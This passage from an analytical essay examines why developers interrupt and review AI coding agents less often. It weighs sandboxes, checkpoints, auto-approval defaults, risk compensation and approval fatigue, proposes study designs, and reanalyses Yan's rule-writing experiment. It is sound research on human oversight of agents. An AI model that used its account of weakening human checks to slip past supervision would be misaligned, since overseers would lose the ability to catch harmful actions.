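Claude Code's sandbox, for example, arrived on Mac and Linux but not on native Windows. Suppose that after 20 October, supervision fell on Mac and Linux but stayed the same on Windows. A new model would be unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups got the same models. But few people may have turned the sandbox on, which would make its effect hard to detect. If 10% of Mac and Linux users turned it on and interrupted the agent half as often as a result, the average interruption rate across all Mac and Linux users would fall by only 5%. The two groups' rates could easily diverge by that much for other reasons.

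Two shorter gaps could help separate the effect of checkpoints from that of better models. Anthropic delayed the switch to Sonnet 4.5 until 4 October for customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, though they could already update to the version with checkpoints. Pro subscribers had to buy extra usage to try Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from its release on 24 November until 3 December. People take longer than a few days to change their habits, so these gaps could show only quick reactions.

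Cursor first offered its sandbox only to individual plans on macOS. It went back to the old allow rules whenever the user picked a model that didn't support sandboxing, so the same developer could work both with and without the sandbox, although the model would have changed too.

The switch to auto mode by default in August 2026 affected the most people at once. A study of it would need to measure something the setting doesn't control, such as how often developers look at the changed code afterwards. Suppose users on the switched plans looked at the code after 60% of tasks before the switch and 52% after it, while Enterprise users went from 70% to 67%. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two drops, or 5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch.

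Users who had pinned a different default make a poor comparison group, because they chose that setting deliberately. Teams whose administrator had set the default make a somewhat better one, since most of their members didn't choose the setting themselves. Any rise in auto mode use in the week before the default changed would have come from the announcement or the end of the classifier charge.

But auto mode both removes prompts and adds protection, so this study couldn't show whether feeling protected makes people careless. To test that, Anthropic could invite a random half of its users to turn on the sandbox in regular permissions mode, which keeps the prompts. Suppose 25% of the invited users have it on, compared with 5% of the others, and the invited group answers prompts 0.4 seconds faster on average. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2, the difference in uptake, gives an effect of 2 seconds per prompt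 among people who turned the sandbox on because of the invitation. The invitation would have to avoid telling people that they can relax.

People can answer faster without reading less, so a smaller laboratory study could track their eye movements. In one eye-tracking study of code review that Salerno and colleagues cite, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

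No vendor appears to have published any of these comparisons.

### The nearest published experiment

Yan's simulated day of agent actions comes closest to a randomised test. One group first wrote four rules about what the assistant could do, while another was asked to approve each action. Among the 94 participants in the original random assignment, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points).

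So giving people a protection they set up themselves led to more overreach. The rule-writers also seemed more lenient when a prompt appeared. In the full sample, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt, compared with 40.3% for people who approved everything by hand.

This looks like risk compensation, but Yan cautions that the approval rates don't establish a causal effect. The rules had already dealt with some actions, and people may have minded the ones that still triggered a prompt less.

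That sorting probably isn't the whole explanation. The 35 rule-writers faced seven overreaching actions each, or 245 in total. They were prompted about 199 of these and approved 133. Even if they had been asked about the other 46 and refused them all, they would have approved 54%, still about 14 points more than the manual group. However, Yan recruited more than half of the rule-writers later, when there was no random assignment to the other groups, so the rule-writers may have been different kinds of people from those in the manual group.

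A written rule also differs from a sandbox, which limits the damage from an action the user approves, and from a checkpoint, which lets the user undo one. Writing rules about an assistant might make people more comfortable with it for reasons unrelated to feeling protected.

### What each cause predicts

Several of these causes can operate together. A developer with a better model might hand over longer tasks, which produce more prompts, and then turn on a sandbox because they are tired of answering them. The most useful evidence comes from people affected by one cause but not another, such as Windows users who got the new models but not the sandbox.

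| Candidate cause | What it predicts | What the evidence shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox removes prompts | Prompts fall as soon as a user turns it on, even if the user trusts the agent no more than before | Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts but doesn't explain the comparison |
| Vendor changes the default | Auto-approval jumps on the switch date, but only on the switched plans | Vendors have published the dates but not usage before and after |
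| Risk compensation | The same person reads prompts less carefully once protected, even if the number of prompts stays the same | Three of 18 interviewees describe this; Wu and colleagues found no link between safeguards and autonomy |
| Familiarity | The same person approves more with experience, even without a new safeguard | Reviewers' approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% to 36.8% |
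| Better models | People intervene less after a release, including people with no sandbox | Interventions at Anthropic fell as success rates rose, but safeguards arrived in the same months |
| Approval fatigue | People take less care as prompts add up, and more care when there are fewer | Refusals of a dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% as prompts added up, but among different testers; in Yan's experiment, fewer prompts didn't help |
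| Selection effect | People who become heavy users already auto-approve more in their first sessions | Anthropic probably has the data but hasn't published it |
| Reverse causation | People stop checking first and get a safeguard afterwards | Fatigue and broad allow rules came before the sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor |
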